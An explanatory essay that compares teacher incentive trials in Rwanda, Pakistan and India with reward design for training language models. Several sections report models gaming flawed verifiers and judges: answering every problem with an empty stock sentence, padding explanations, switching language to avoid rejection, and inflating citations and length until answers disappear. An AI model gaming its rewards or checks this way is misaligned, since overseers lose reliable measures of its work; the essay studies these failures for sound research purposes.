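Some of these teachers taught most of the students in their group, and others taught only a few. Imberman and Lovenheim (2013) reasoned that a teacher with a larger share of the students has more influence on whether the group wins. In *Incentive Strength and Teacher Productivity*, they compared how students' scores varied with their teacher's share before and after the bonuses began.

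Among teachers with very small shares, each additional 10 percentage points of share raised scores by 0.05–0.09 SD. This benefit shrank as the share grew, and disappeared at around 20–30%, which corresponds to a group of three to five teachers if each teaches the same number of students. The average share in New York was well below 20%, so its groups may have been too large. Imberman and Lovenheim estimate that the Houston bonuses raised average scores by 0.03 SD in English and 0.10 SD in social studies.

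When the same teacher taught two grades, scores rose more in the grade where the teacher had the larger share. This also supports the explanation, although the study was not a randomized experiment.

However, Imberman and Lovenheim found no gain on a second mathematics test that carried no reward. A larger share of the reward gives a teacher a stronger incentive to raise the rewarded score, whether through better lessons or more test preparation. Making groups smaller can therefore solve free-riding without fixing a poor measure.

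### When verifier errors are random

A verifier's errors are random if the probability of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. They are systematic if it also depends on something else about the answer, such as its format or a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that whether errors are random or systematic usually matters more than the overall error rate.

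Random errors shrink the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the remaining difference is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J, the difference between them, is 0.7. Theory predicts that a model will learn more slowly when J is between 0 and 1 than when it is 1, learn nothing when J is 0, and get worse when J is negative.

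Models can learn even when many of their rewards are wrong at random. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still went from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, it failed to learn, as the theory predicts. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% reversed, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

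Training can average out errors over far more results than a yearly bonus can. A teacher gets one result a year from perhaps 25 students, while one pass through Ye and colleagues' coding tasks, with 32 attempts at each, would give more than 177,000 graded attempts. But errors can still slow learning, which can leave a model worse when the computing budget runs out. In another study in the review, random errors lowered final results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and task, although the training settings may have caused part of the drop.

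### When a model can learn to trigger the error

Systematic false positives are more dangerous, because training makes whatever triggers them more common. Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems. When their verifier also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When it instead accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", success leveled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage, because it gave the model too little advantage.

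Accidental flaws can be just as harmful. In one run, an AI judge tended to approve answers that began like a line of reasoning, and eventually 94% of the outputs from the model being trained were "Thought Process:".

A model has to produce whatever triggers a mistaken reward before training can reinforce it. Weak tests in a set of programming tasks inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed results on new tasks, and the inflation did not grow over 800 training steps. The model had not learned to write wrong programs that those tests would accept.

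False negatives usually come from rigid checks. In an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, most of them in an unexpected language, format or notation. A model can also learn to avoid being wrongly rejected. When one verifier rejected answers in English, the model switched to Chinese, which restored its reward but would be a poor result for an English-speaking user.

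False negatives and false positives have different remedies. Developers can reduce false negatives by sending only the rejected answers to a second verifier. One such method added 2.6–2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. It can't catch false positives because it doesn't recheck accepted answers.

An error rate measured before training can also become inaccurate later. In a test outside training, one AI verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

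### Whether false positives do more harm

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares seven kinds of flawed verifier on one task. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could calculate exactly which features of the request had decided the outcome. The true reward was highest when an explanation cited all of those features and no others.

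The model scored 0.73 before training. The table shows its true reward after 150 training steps, with two figures where the researchers did two runs.

| Verifier | Flaw | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| AI judge | May misread which features are cited | 0.87 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell similar features apart | 0.84, 0.81 |
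| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
| Recall only | Doesn't penalize irrelevant features | 0.69 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.67, 0.64 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations, because a longer list of features is more likely to be sufficient. A typical padded explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. With the outcome-only verifier, almost every explanation named the right decision, so all the attempts in a group usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The outdated rules did little harm because they seldom changed which of two explanations scored higher.

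The researchers call the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher its *selection error*. They found that the loss of true reward roughly followed

loss = k × selection error × share of steps with a training signal.

The constant *k* was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which scored explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which scored them too low. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal at every step, the predicted losses are 0.36 and 0.15, so the same amount of misranking leads to about 2.3 times as much loss when the verifier is optimistic.

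That ratio is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.3. A second version of the experiment gave a ratio of 3.2, but its interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5 and the losses were much smaller. The researchers trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters. The optimistic and pessimistic verifiers also differed in other ways. Four of the seven pessimistic runs used random noise, which a model can't exploit, while some of the optimistic runs rewarded padding. The ratio may therefore reflect the effect of exploitable errors more than that of false positives in general.

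Studies of purely random errors disagree on whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. In a programming experiment with J fixed at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. But Mitsuhashi and colleagues found random false negatives more harmful on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi also report that some researchers recommend concentrating on avoiding false positives, while others recommend maximizing J.

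The most puzzling result is that rewards carrying no information can still raise a model's score. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Researchers have proposed that a detail of the training method amplified a useful habit the model already had, that the model had already seen the benchmark, or that random rewards help stronger models in general. The gains mostly did not appear in other model families. This is a serious problem for the field because 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

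### One reward for a long task or a team

A correct verifier can still reward the wrong actions if it checks only the final result of a long task. Under GRPO, a useless step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment.

With enough attempts, outcome rewards can reveal which steps are useful. Suppose an agent runs the existing tests before editing in half its attempts, and doing so raises an attempt's chance of success from 40% to 50%. The attempts with this step will earn more on average, but it takes about 200 attempts with it and 200 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the step raised the chance of success by only 1 percentage point, it would take about 100 times as many attempts.

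Some training methods reduce this noise with a critic, a second network that estimates the chance of success at each point. If the estimate rises from 40% to 50% after a step, the step gets 0.10 credit even if the attempt later fails. Value-added measures similarly compare a student's result with a prediction based on the student's starting point. In both cases, a poor prediction gives credit to the wrong step or teacher.

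A single final reward can also work without a critic, as it did for Ye and colleagues' coding agents. Only a direct comparison could show whether finer-grained credit would have achieved the same with less computing.

A shared reward affects a team of AI agents differently from a team of teachers. Dividing the reward by 16 gives a teacher less reason to work, but it doesn't change the updates in the usual version of GRPO. Training would favor free-riding if each agent also received a private penalty for effort, as in the game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

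Even without such a penalty, the other agents add noise to the shared reward. If a team's score is the sum of 16 independent and equally variable contributions, judging one agent's action takes about 16 times as many attempts as it would if that agent worked alone. A developer can instead rerun the task with a standard action in place of the agent's own and compare the results, but each comparison needs at least one more run.

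Verifier errors make credit assignment even harder, because one false positive at the end of a 500-turn attempt rewards all 500 turns. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers used for long agent tasks, but no studies of how those verifiers' errors affect training.

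## Rewarding the work instead of the result

A process reward depends directly on useful conduct, such as a teacher's attendance or an agent's sound reasoning. It can reduce the role of luck, because a teacher who comes to work every day earns an attendance bonus even if the class has a bad day on the exam. But someone has to observe the conduct and record it honestly, and the conduct has to lead to learning.

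### Cameras in one-teacher schools

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, runs village schools for children who might otherwise not attend school. Each school has one teacher, so it closes when the teacher stays away. In August 2003, unannounced visitors found 44% of the schools closed, although the charity regularly scolded absent teachers and threatened to dismiss them.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, describe a trial in which the charity gave cameras to 57 randomly chosen schools and kept 56 others for comparison. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The camera stamped the date and time on each picture, and a seal showed whether anyone had tampered with the settings. A day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Pay followed from the number of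 days:

monthly pay = Rs. 500 + Rs. 50 × (days worked beyond 10).

A teacher who worked 20 days earned Rs. 1,000, the same as the fixed salary in the comparison schools. A teacher who worked 10 days or fewer earned Rs. 500.

Over the next 30 months, teacher absence averaged 21% in the camera schools and 42% in the others. Children in the camera schools received about 30% more days of teaching and scored 0.17 SD higher after a year. By February 2006, 26% of them had moved on to government schools, compared with 16% in the comparison schools. Four years after the scheme began, teacher attendance was still higher in the camera schools, at 72% compared with 61%.

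Paying teachers for attendance did not seem to make them do less once they arrived. When visitors found a school open, teachers paid for attendance were as likely to be teaching as those in comparison schools. Duflo and colleagues infer that getting to school was the hard part for these teachers and that teaching took little extra effort. Attendance pay would do less for a school whose teachers already come every day but teach badly.

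The photographs were also hard to game. The researchers had both the camera record and an unannounced visit for 1,337 school days. On only 4% of those days, the teacher was missing in the middle of a day that the photographs counted as full. On 13%, visitors found the school open but the day did not count, often because the photographs were less than five hours apart.

### Why impersonal recording mattered

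Attendance pay, and not just the cameras, probably brought teachers to school. Every camera came with attendance pay, so the trial could not test the two separately, but attendance changed with the pay incentive. Near the end of a month, a teacher who had worked very few days could no longer work more than ten and had no extra pay to gain by coming in. When the count restarted on the first day of the next month, attendance jumped among teachers who had not reached the bonus, but not among those who had. The photographs continued throughout, so recording alone would not explain the jump.

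Duflo and colleagues also used the camera schools' data to model teachers' decisions. With the bonus set to zero, their preferred version of the model predicted 12.9 days of work a month, the same number that comparison teachers actually worked. They therefore attribute the extra days worked in the camera schools to the bonus.

The camera made the pay rule hard to bend. Some teachers complained that a day of four hours and 55 minutes earned nothing, but many liked that their pay now depended on their own actions.

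A later scheme for government nurses in Rajasthan shows that an impersonal record is not enough if officials can ignore it. Machines recorded the time and date of nurses' attendance, and a nurse who was absent half the time could lose half her pay. Absence fell by about half in the first few months. The government then began granting many exemptions, and absence soon returned to the level of the comparison group, even though the monitoring continued.

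### When a headteacher gives the marks

A headteacher who judges staff can be lenient without granting any exemptions. Every civil servant in Rwanda signs a yearly performance contract, called *imihigo*, with a bonus of up to 5% of salary. In schools, nearly every teacher used to get top marks and the full bonus, according to *How Rwanda Tied Teacher Pay to Student Learning* by Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organization that helped the government replace the contract. Headteachers chose their own criteria, and one might mark teachers on whether they had swept the classroom and straightened the desks, but none of the contracts measured whether students were learning.

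A headteacher who gives a teacher a low mark gains little and has to work with that teacher the next day. If every teacher gets the full bonus, it becomes part of the salary. GRPO has the same weakness, because the model isn't updated when a judge gives every attempt full marks.

Managers' ratings can work better, as *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) found in a trial with a chain of private schools in Pakistan. The trial randomly assigned 234 schools to one of three contracts for 2018. Teachers in the comparison schools received a 5% raise regardless of performance. In the other schools, raises ranged from zero to 10% according to a teacher's rank within the school. In some of these schools, the rank was based on the principal's or vice-principal's judgement, using criteria each teacher knew in advance. In the rest, it was based on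 students' test results, measured by the percentile method that Barlevy and Neal proposed.

The ranking stopped managers from giving everyone top marks, because only the top tenth of teachers could receive the 10% raise. This may be one reason the scheme did better than Rwanda's old contract, although the two differed in many other ways. The Pakistani schools served well-off families, and their managers observed lessons about twice as often as American principals do.

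Scores rose by 0.086 SD when pay was based on managers' ratings and by 0.092 SD when it was based on test results. The final test also counted towards raises in the schools with test-based pay, so teachers there had a reason to prepare students for it. But the gains were similar or larger on questions from earlier grades and international tests, which the chain's own exams never included. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have been real learning under both contracts.

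The contracts had different effects on teachers' conduct. Teachers paid on managers' ratings came to work six more days than the comparison group's 145. Andrabi and Brown filmed 6,800 hours of lessons. Test preparation increased fivefold under test-based pay, but only from about 8 seconds to 46 seconds in every 20 minutes. Teachers in those schools also yelled at students more, and their teaching scored 0.07 points lower on a seven-point scale.

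Students answered questions about traits such as love of learning, curiosity and ethical behavior. Those in schools that based teachers' pay on managers' ratings scored 0.05 SD higher than those in schools that based it on tests, but this is weak evidence of a difference (significant only at the 10% level). Neither group differed clearly from the comparison schools. The strongest result was that more students wanted to change schools under test-based pay.

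Pay based on managers' ratings thus raised scores as much as test-based pay did and avoided some of its side effects, but the managers still took test results into account. When Andrabi and Brown asked them to rate hypothetical teachers, they gave students' progress in tests twice as much weight as attendance or classroom control. Where managers had set goals that emphasized test scores, their ratings raised scores but harmed students' attitudes. Pay based on a manager's judgement can therefore have the same side effects as test-based pay if the manager cares mainly about scores.

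### Fair but inaccurate judges

Andrabi and Brown explain the results with a version of the multitask model in which each extra hour of an activity is more tiring than the last. The learning that an incentive produces is then

‖f‖ × ‖g‖ × cos θ.

Here f lists how much each activity adds to learning, and g lists how much it adds to the teacher's pay. If we draw f and g as arrows, ‖f‖ and ‖g‖ are their lengths and θ is the angle between them. The cosine of θ measures how closely pay aligns with value. It is 1 when activities are paid exactly in proportion to their value, and 0 when pay and value are unrelated.

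In the earlier classroom example, with good teaching listed first and drilling second, f is (1, 0.2) and g is (0.5, 1), which gives an alignment of 0.61. Ratings from a manager who valued both activities correctly would have an alignment of 1, but random errors in the ratings weaken the connection between work and pay, which makes g shorter. If g under the manager's ratings were less than 61% as long as g under test-based pay, paying for the biased test would produce more learning than paying for the manager's fair but error-prone ratings.

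On average, teachers in Pakistan thought managers' ratings reflected their effort better than test results did. But in the fifth of schools where teachers considered their manager least accurate, the ratings had no detectable effect on test scores. Those schools may also have differed in other ways.

### Rwanda's second attempt

Rwanda's new contract combines observed conduct with test results. A similar combination had raised learning in a randomized trial there a few years earlier. But in 2022 the government raised salaries by 88% for primary teachers and 40% for secondary teachers, so it was unclear whether a bonus would still matter.

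Starting in the 2022–23 school year, IPA, a research group at Georgetown University and the government developed a program called Supporting Teacher Achievement in Rwandan Schools (STARS). Its contracts scored teachers in five areas:

- presence, checked by unannounced visits;
- preparation, meaning the quality of lesson plans, also checked on those visits;
- pedagogy, judged by observing lessons;
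- participation in the national data system, meaning accurate and consistent entry of students' results;
- pupil learning gains, measured against earlier performance.

A score of 80 or more earned a bonus of 5% of salary, 70 to 79 earned 3%, and anything lower earned nothing. The researchers tried eight versions over three years.

| Year | Schools and teachers | Effects on teachers' work | Effects on learning |
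|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 248 schools, 4,762 teachers | Better lesson plans, teaching and data entry | No measurable gain |
| 2024 | 345 schools, 6,664 teachers | Preparation and teaching still strong, data entry up 5 percentage points | Early gains in some versions |
| 2025 | 345 schools, 6,485 teachers | Teachers 11–15 points more likely to have a lesson plan ready | 0.6 years of extra learning in the strongest version |

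The first year shows that measures of conduct can mislead. Teachers improved on what visitors and officials could see, but their students did not measurably learn more. A government that had measured only lesson plans and data entry would have called the year a success. However, IPA considers a delay in learning gains normal for performance pay, and better preparation may take time to show up in test results.

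In 2024, the versions that showed early gains involved headteachers' evaluations, contracts for the headteachers themselves, or a second test for students. The strongest version in 2025 rewarded both teachers and headteachers for student learning. Headteachers could be generous under the old contract without losing anything themselves. The 2025 version gives them a stake in whether their teachers are effective, which may make them more careful judges. It also gives them a reason to tolerate inflated results, so the second test may be an important safeguard.

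All these figures come from the implementers. IPA gives no margin of error for the 0.6 years, and if all six versions were equally good, picking the one with the best result would exaggerate its effect by about 1.3 standard errors on average. The policy that introduced the new contract was approved in November 2024, before the 2025 results existed.

In 2025–26 the contract became national policy, covering 107,411 teachers in 3,548 schools. Contracts for vocational schools were due to follow in 2026–27. A national program leaves no obvious comparison group, so its effect will be harder to measure than the pilot's.

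The weights of the five areas also matter, but IPA's account does not include them. If each area counted for 20 points, a teacher with full marks for presence, preparation, pedagogy and data entry would score 80 and earn the top bonus even if students learned nothing. A designer can prevent this by giving more weight to learning or by requiring a minimum learning gain.

### Scoring each step of a model's reasoning

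The closest AI counterpart to a lesson observer is a process reward model, a neural network that reads a solution and estimates whether each step is correct or useful. A common formula, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is

reward for a step = log(estimated probability that the step is correct).

If the reward for each step is the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct, a step that is certain to be correct earns zero and any other step earns a negative reward. If training adds up these rewards, a solution with ten steps, each rated 90% likely to be correct, earns −1.05, while a single harmless sentence rated at 99% earns −0.01. A careful solution to a hard problem can therefore earn less than a response that barely attempts it.

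In 2023, Lightman and colleagues showed that feedback on individual steps could be highly effective in mathematics. More recent experiments have tested what happens when a model can earn its entire reward by getting high scores from the judge that grades its steps.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, using a process reward model's scores as the only reward. With Skywork as the reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%.

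To find out what Skywork was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Before training it had been 0.246, so the share of the gain that depended on wording was

(0.641 − 0.472) ÷ (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%.

The rest of the gain survived the rewording, but it was not correct reasoning either, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

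The other judge, from the Qwen family, looked for mistakes and scored a solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes for the judge to find.

The experiment shows that neither judge could be trusted as the only source of reward. But this small model could solve very few AIME problems to begin with, so we can't conclude that process rewards would ruin a capable model.

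Repetition can also raise a process reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to evaluate answers and earned a process reward when its criticisms resembled those that people had written. Late in training, it began to repeat the same criticisms, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repeated arguments, which addresses repetition but not other ways of gaming the reward.

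A process reward can work well when the judge is accurate. The exact verifier in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* improved the model's explanations. It was a process reward because it graded the model's reasons as well as its decision, but it depended on an unusual task in which a program could list every valid reason.

The same experiments show why behavior learned from a poor process reward can be hard to notice later. A model that had learned to pad its explanations kept doing so on real access policies, citing nearly every feature. It got the highest overall score of any version tested because the scoring formula happened to favor long lists on those policies.

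### A legal model that stopped answering

A developer can also have an AI judge check finished answers for visible features. In the earlier rubric experiments, this made answers more complete but less correct. A rubric that covers only appearances is like a headteacher checking whether the desks are straight.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately built a reward of this kind for legal questions, using a simple program instead of a judge:

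reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length.

The program measured each feature relative to the untrained model's usual level, and the reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and tested it on 320 yes-or-no questions.

| Average result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
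| Responses with a yes-or-no answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The model sounded more like a lawyer but rarely answered the question. When it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. The 66% figure comes from only about 35 answers, and accuracy fell on a smaller set of questions, so it is unclear whether the model's legal ability changed.

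It is also unclear whether the model learned to avoid answering. Each response had a limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the prompt told the model to put its answer at the end. Because the reward kept increasing with length beyond this limit, responses grew until the answer no longer fit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate this explanation from a learned preference for not answering. A test with a higher limit would help distinguish the two. Sahoo and Shenk also ran the training only once.

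The paper gives a proof that never answering is the best response to a reward based on citations, jargon and length. The proof mostly shows that this reward gives no reason to answer. Two responses with the same citations, jargon and length get the same reward, even if only one includes an answer. Not answering has a clear advantage only when an answer takes up space that could hold more citations or jargon, or when responses with answers are shorter.

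Adding a small bonus for correctness might not solve the problem. Under this reward, the bare response "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the trained model's responses averaged about 1.0. A correct short answer would need a bonus of more than 2 to match them. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest asking for the answer first and rewarding less length than the limit allows.

Their safeguards had weaknesses too. They had designed a score to detect showy responses, but it depended almost entirely on length. It rose to nearly its maximum for everything the trained model wrote, so it was no longer useful for comparing responses. A check on the format of case names passed all 12 that the model produced, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times. Only a case database search could show which cases existed.

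### Combining conduct and results

A reliable check on the result is hard to fool but doesn't show which steps were useful. Process rewards do, but *VeriGate* (2026) points out that they usually come from learned models that can be wrong. Many developers therefore want to use both.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tried this with an agent that edited film trailers. One AI model rated every turn of an attempt. The final edit earned a separate outcome reward, which came from an exact comparison with the real trailer, from a different AI model or from both, depending on the task. The researchers combined the two rewards as follows:

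advantage of a turn = advantage of the whole attempt + λ × advantage of that turn.

The weight λ controls how much the process reward matters. Suppose a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.38 and λ is 0.5. A turn that the judge rates one standard deviation above average gets −0.38 + 0.5 = +0.12, so training makes that turn more likely even though the attempt failed. If every attempt at a task earns the same outcome reward, the process reward provides the only signal. This is useful when the judge is right, but the outcome reward can't correct the judge's mistakes in that case.

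With λ fixed at 0.5, the agent at first used its tools better and inspected the footage more often. Later it reasoned for too long and made unnecessary tool calls. Its process reward kept rising, but it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. By the end, it did worse on three of the four task types than an agent trained only on outcomes.

The best results came from starting with the process reward and reducing its weight to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates. This raised the overall score to 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcomes alone and 0.284 before training. The gain was largest on adding sound and transitions, a type of task that took more than 60 turns on average, where the score was 0.293, compared with 0.201 for outcomes alone. The test included only 26 of these tasks, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain. On the three shorter types of task, the process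 reward added little or nothing. This pattern suggests that process rewards are most useful early in training on long tasks, before the agent has learned how to get high scores from the judge.

How a developer combines the rewards also affects what an agent can exploit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and well-presented reasoning earns up to 1 more. If the agent can earn these separately, a wrong answer with well-presented reasoning can earn as much as a correct answer with no explanation. If the developer rewards reasoning only when the answer is correct, the wrong answer earns nothing. But this rule removes the training signal when every attempt fails, which is when feedback on individual steps could help most.

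Adding a second reward protects better against hacking if the trick that raises the first reward doesn't also raise the second. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports an experiment on a task where models could manipulate their own evaluation. The researchers combined the exploitable outcome check with a learned judge that tried to distinguish the model's output from human demonstrations. The model rarely hacked and became nearly as accurate as one trained with a correct reward. When the judge's score was the only reward, the model also rarely hacked, but its accuracy hardly improved. The judge therefore discouraged hacking, but the model needed the outcome check to learn the task.

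The researchers think that once hacking became common, the judge learned to recognize it as the model's work and gave it a lower reward. A fixed list of features could not adapt this way. The protection still depends on how many of the demonstrations include hacking. In this experiment, 10% did. If most had, hacking would have been little evidence that the model had produced an output.

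## Which teachers stay and which dispositions training strengthens

Average results can rise after a school system introduces bonuses even if no teacher works differently. Suppose half of a district's teachers raise scores by 0.2 SD a year and the other half don't raise them at all, so the average gain is 0.10 SD. If the bonus attracts good teachers and weak ones leave, until 60% of teachers are good, the average rises to 0.12 SD. If every teacher also works harder and adds 0.05 SD, it reaches 0.17 SD. Someone comparing the district before and after would see an increase of 0.07 SD, but couldn't tell that 0.02 SD of it came from selection.

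Most trials of teacher pay can't measure selection, because they offer the bonus to existing teachers and last only a few years. Supporters of performance pay expect it to attract people who know they will teach well, while critics expect it to attract people who care more about money than about children.

### Two lotteries in Rwanda

In *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2020) separated the two effects by randomizing twice. Six Rwandan districts were hiring upper-primary teachers for the 2016 school year. The researchers treated each combination of district and subject group as a separate labor market, because a teaching diploma qualifies its holder for only one subject group. They drew lots to decide which contract to advertise in each market. They advertised a bonus in seven markets, a fixed payment in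 seven and a mixture in four.

After the districts had placed the new teachers, a second lottery assigned each of 164 schools either a bonus contract or a fixed-payment contract. Some teachers therefore worked under a different contract from the one they had applied for.

| | Applied for a fixed payment | Applied for a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for a fixed payment | A | B |
| Worked for a bonus | C | D |

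Groups A and B worked under the same contract, so any difference between them comes from who applied. The same is true of C and D. Groups A and C answered the same advertisement, so any difference between them comes from how they worked. Comparing A with D gives the total effect.

The bonus contract paid RWF 100,000, about 15% of a year's salary, to the top fifth of teachers in each district. The fixed contract paid every teacher RWF 20,000, so both paid the same on average. The ranking combined students' progress, measured by the pay-for-percentile method, with attendance, lesson planning and observed teaching, much like the later STARS contracts.

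Switching people's contracts could have caused resentment that looked like an effect of the contract, so the researchers gave every new recruit another RWF 80,000 for staying the year. A teacher who had hoped to win RWF 100,000 but ended up with the fixed payment of RWF 20,000 still received RWF 100,000 in total. No recruit turned down the new contract, and the researchers found no sign that the unexpected switch affected performance.

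Advertising a bonus did not change how skilled the applicants or the new teachers were, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a small decline. It did attract teachers who were less generous in a game where each received RWF 2,000 to keep or to spend on packets of school supplies for students. Their students still learned at least as much as other recruits' students.

Working for a bonus raised learning by 0.11 SD on average over the two years, and by 0.16 SD in the second. The total effect in the second year, including selection, was 0.20 SD, which would make the selection effect 0.04 SD, or about a fifth of the total. But that estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 18 labor markets, and Leaver and colleagues conclude only that the bonus did not attract worse teachers.

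The new teachers' attendance was also 8 percentage points higher under the bonus, although attendance had been close to 90% before the trial. Observers rated their teaching 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale. Teachers working for bonuses were no more likely to quit, and the bonus did not noticeably change which kinds of teachers left.

### How a less motivated recruit can teach as well

Leaver and colleagues describe a teacher by two numbers. Ability, θ, is how much each unit of effort adds to performance. Intrinsic motivation, τ, is how much satisfaction the teacher gets from each unit of effort, regardless of pay. Their bonus was a contest, but a bonus of b for each unit of performance makes the calculation simpler. The teacher then chooses effort e to maximize

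salary + b·θ·e + τ·e − e²,

where e² is the burden of the work. The best choice is e = (τ + b·θ) ÷ 2. Without a bonus it is τ ÷ 2, so in this model the effort norm depends only on intrinsic motivation.

| Recruit | Performance on a fixed wage | Performance with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated (τ = 2, θ = 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Able (τ = 0.5, θ = 2) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The able recruit has more to gain from a bonus, so is more likely to apply for a job that offers one. With the bonus, this recruit outperforms the motivated one, but without it does only half as well. A school system that recruits with bonuses and later abolishes them could end up with worse teaching than it started with.

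The Rwandan results do not support that worry, because the effect of working for a bonus did not detectably depend on which contract a teacher had applied for. They also count against the idea that bonuses destroy intrinsic motivation. If the bonus had lowered τ by more than it added through b·θ, teachers would have worked less, but their students learned more. A permanent scheme might still change who trains to be a teacher. The trial could not affect that decision because its applicants already had their diplomas.

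### Where selection mattered more

In *Inducing Positive Sorting through Performance Pay*, Brown and Andrabi found much stronger selection in Pakistani private schools. They recorded which contracts teachers preferred and combined this with a randomized trial of performance pay. Teachers who raised test scores more, and those who responded more strongly to performance pay, were more likely to choose it. The total effect on test scores, including this sorting, was about twice the effect on existing teachers alone.

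Sorting was stronger among teachers who knew more about their own performance and could change schools more easily. That may explain the contrast with Rwanda, where qualified applicants were 27 years old on average and many had probably taught too little to know whether they would be good teachers and choose a contract on that basis.

Sorting can help one school without raising learning across the country. If performance pay attracts a good teacher from a nearby school, the students there lose that teacher. Total learning rises only if bonuses bring better people into teaching, move weak teachers out of it or place teachers where they are more useful.

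Most American evidence on selection is quasi-experimental: researchers compare groups that a policy happened to treat differently. In Washington, D.C., teachers whose ratings fell just below a threshold were more likely to quit, and their replacements performed better. In Wisconsin, a reform let about half the school districts base pay on performance, and teachers with high value-added scores became more likely to move to those districts and less likely to quit. Leaver and colleagues cite both results. The Washington comparison is more convincing for teachers near the threshold, but it provides little evidence about those far from it.

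Dallas offered extra pay to teachers with strong records who agreed to work in its lowest-achieving schools. Scores in those schools rose quickly, almost to the district average. When the district withdrew most of the money, many of the highly rated teachers left and scores fell. The rise and fall are strong evidence that who taught there mattered, though the schools also changed in other ways. Because the teachers came from other schools in the district, the district as a whole gained less than these schools did.

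In South Carolina, a program for disadvantaged schools combined performance pay with coaching. Cohodes, Eren and Ozturk used schools' different joining dates to estimate its effects, and found that former students completed more education and were less often involved in crime. The teaching staff hardly changed, so teacher selection is an unlikely explanation. But the study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the coaching.

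### A payment and an update

A bonus works on teachers because they know about it, want the money and expect to earn it. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a model in training doesn't have to want its reward, or even have a concept of it. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the model.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO makes two passing attempts at a coding task, one that began by working out what the user needed and another that began by guessing what the tests would check. GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage, so training strengthens both habits. Thinking about the tests becomes more common only if it already occurs in some attempts and those attempts score higher than the rest.

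Reward hacking is therefore not by itself evidence that a model pursues reward. The model that answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" had learned a sentence that scored well, and it could learn this without understanding why the sentence scored well. But Turner's argument doesn't rule out a model that does pursue reward, so developers have to find out whether theirs does.

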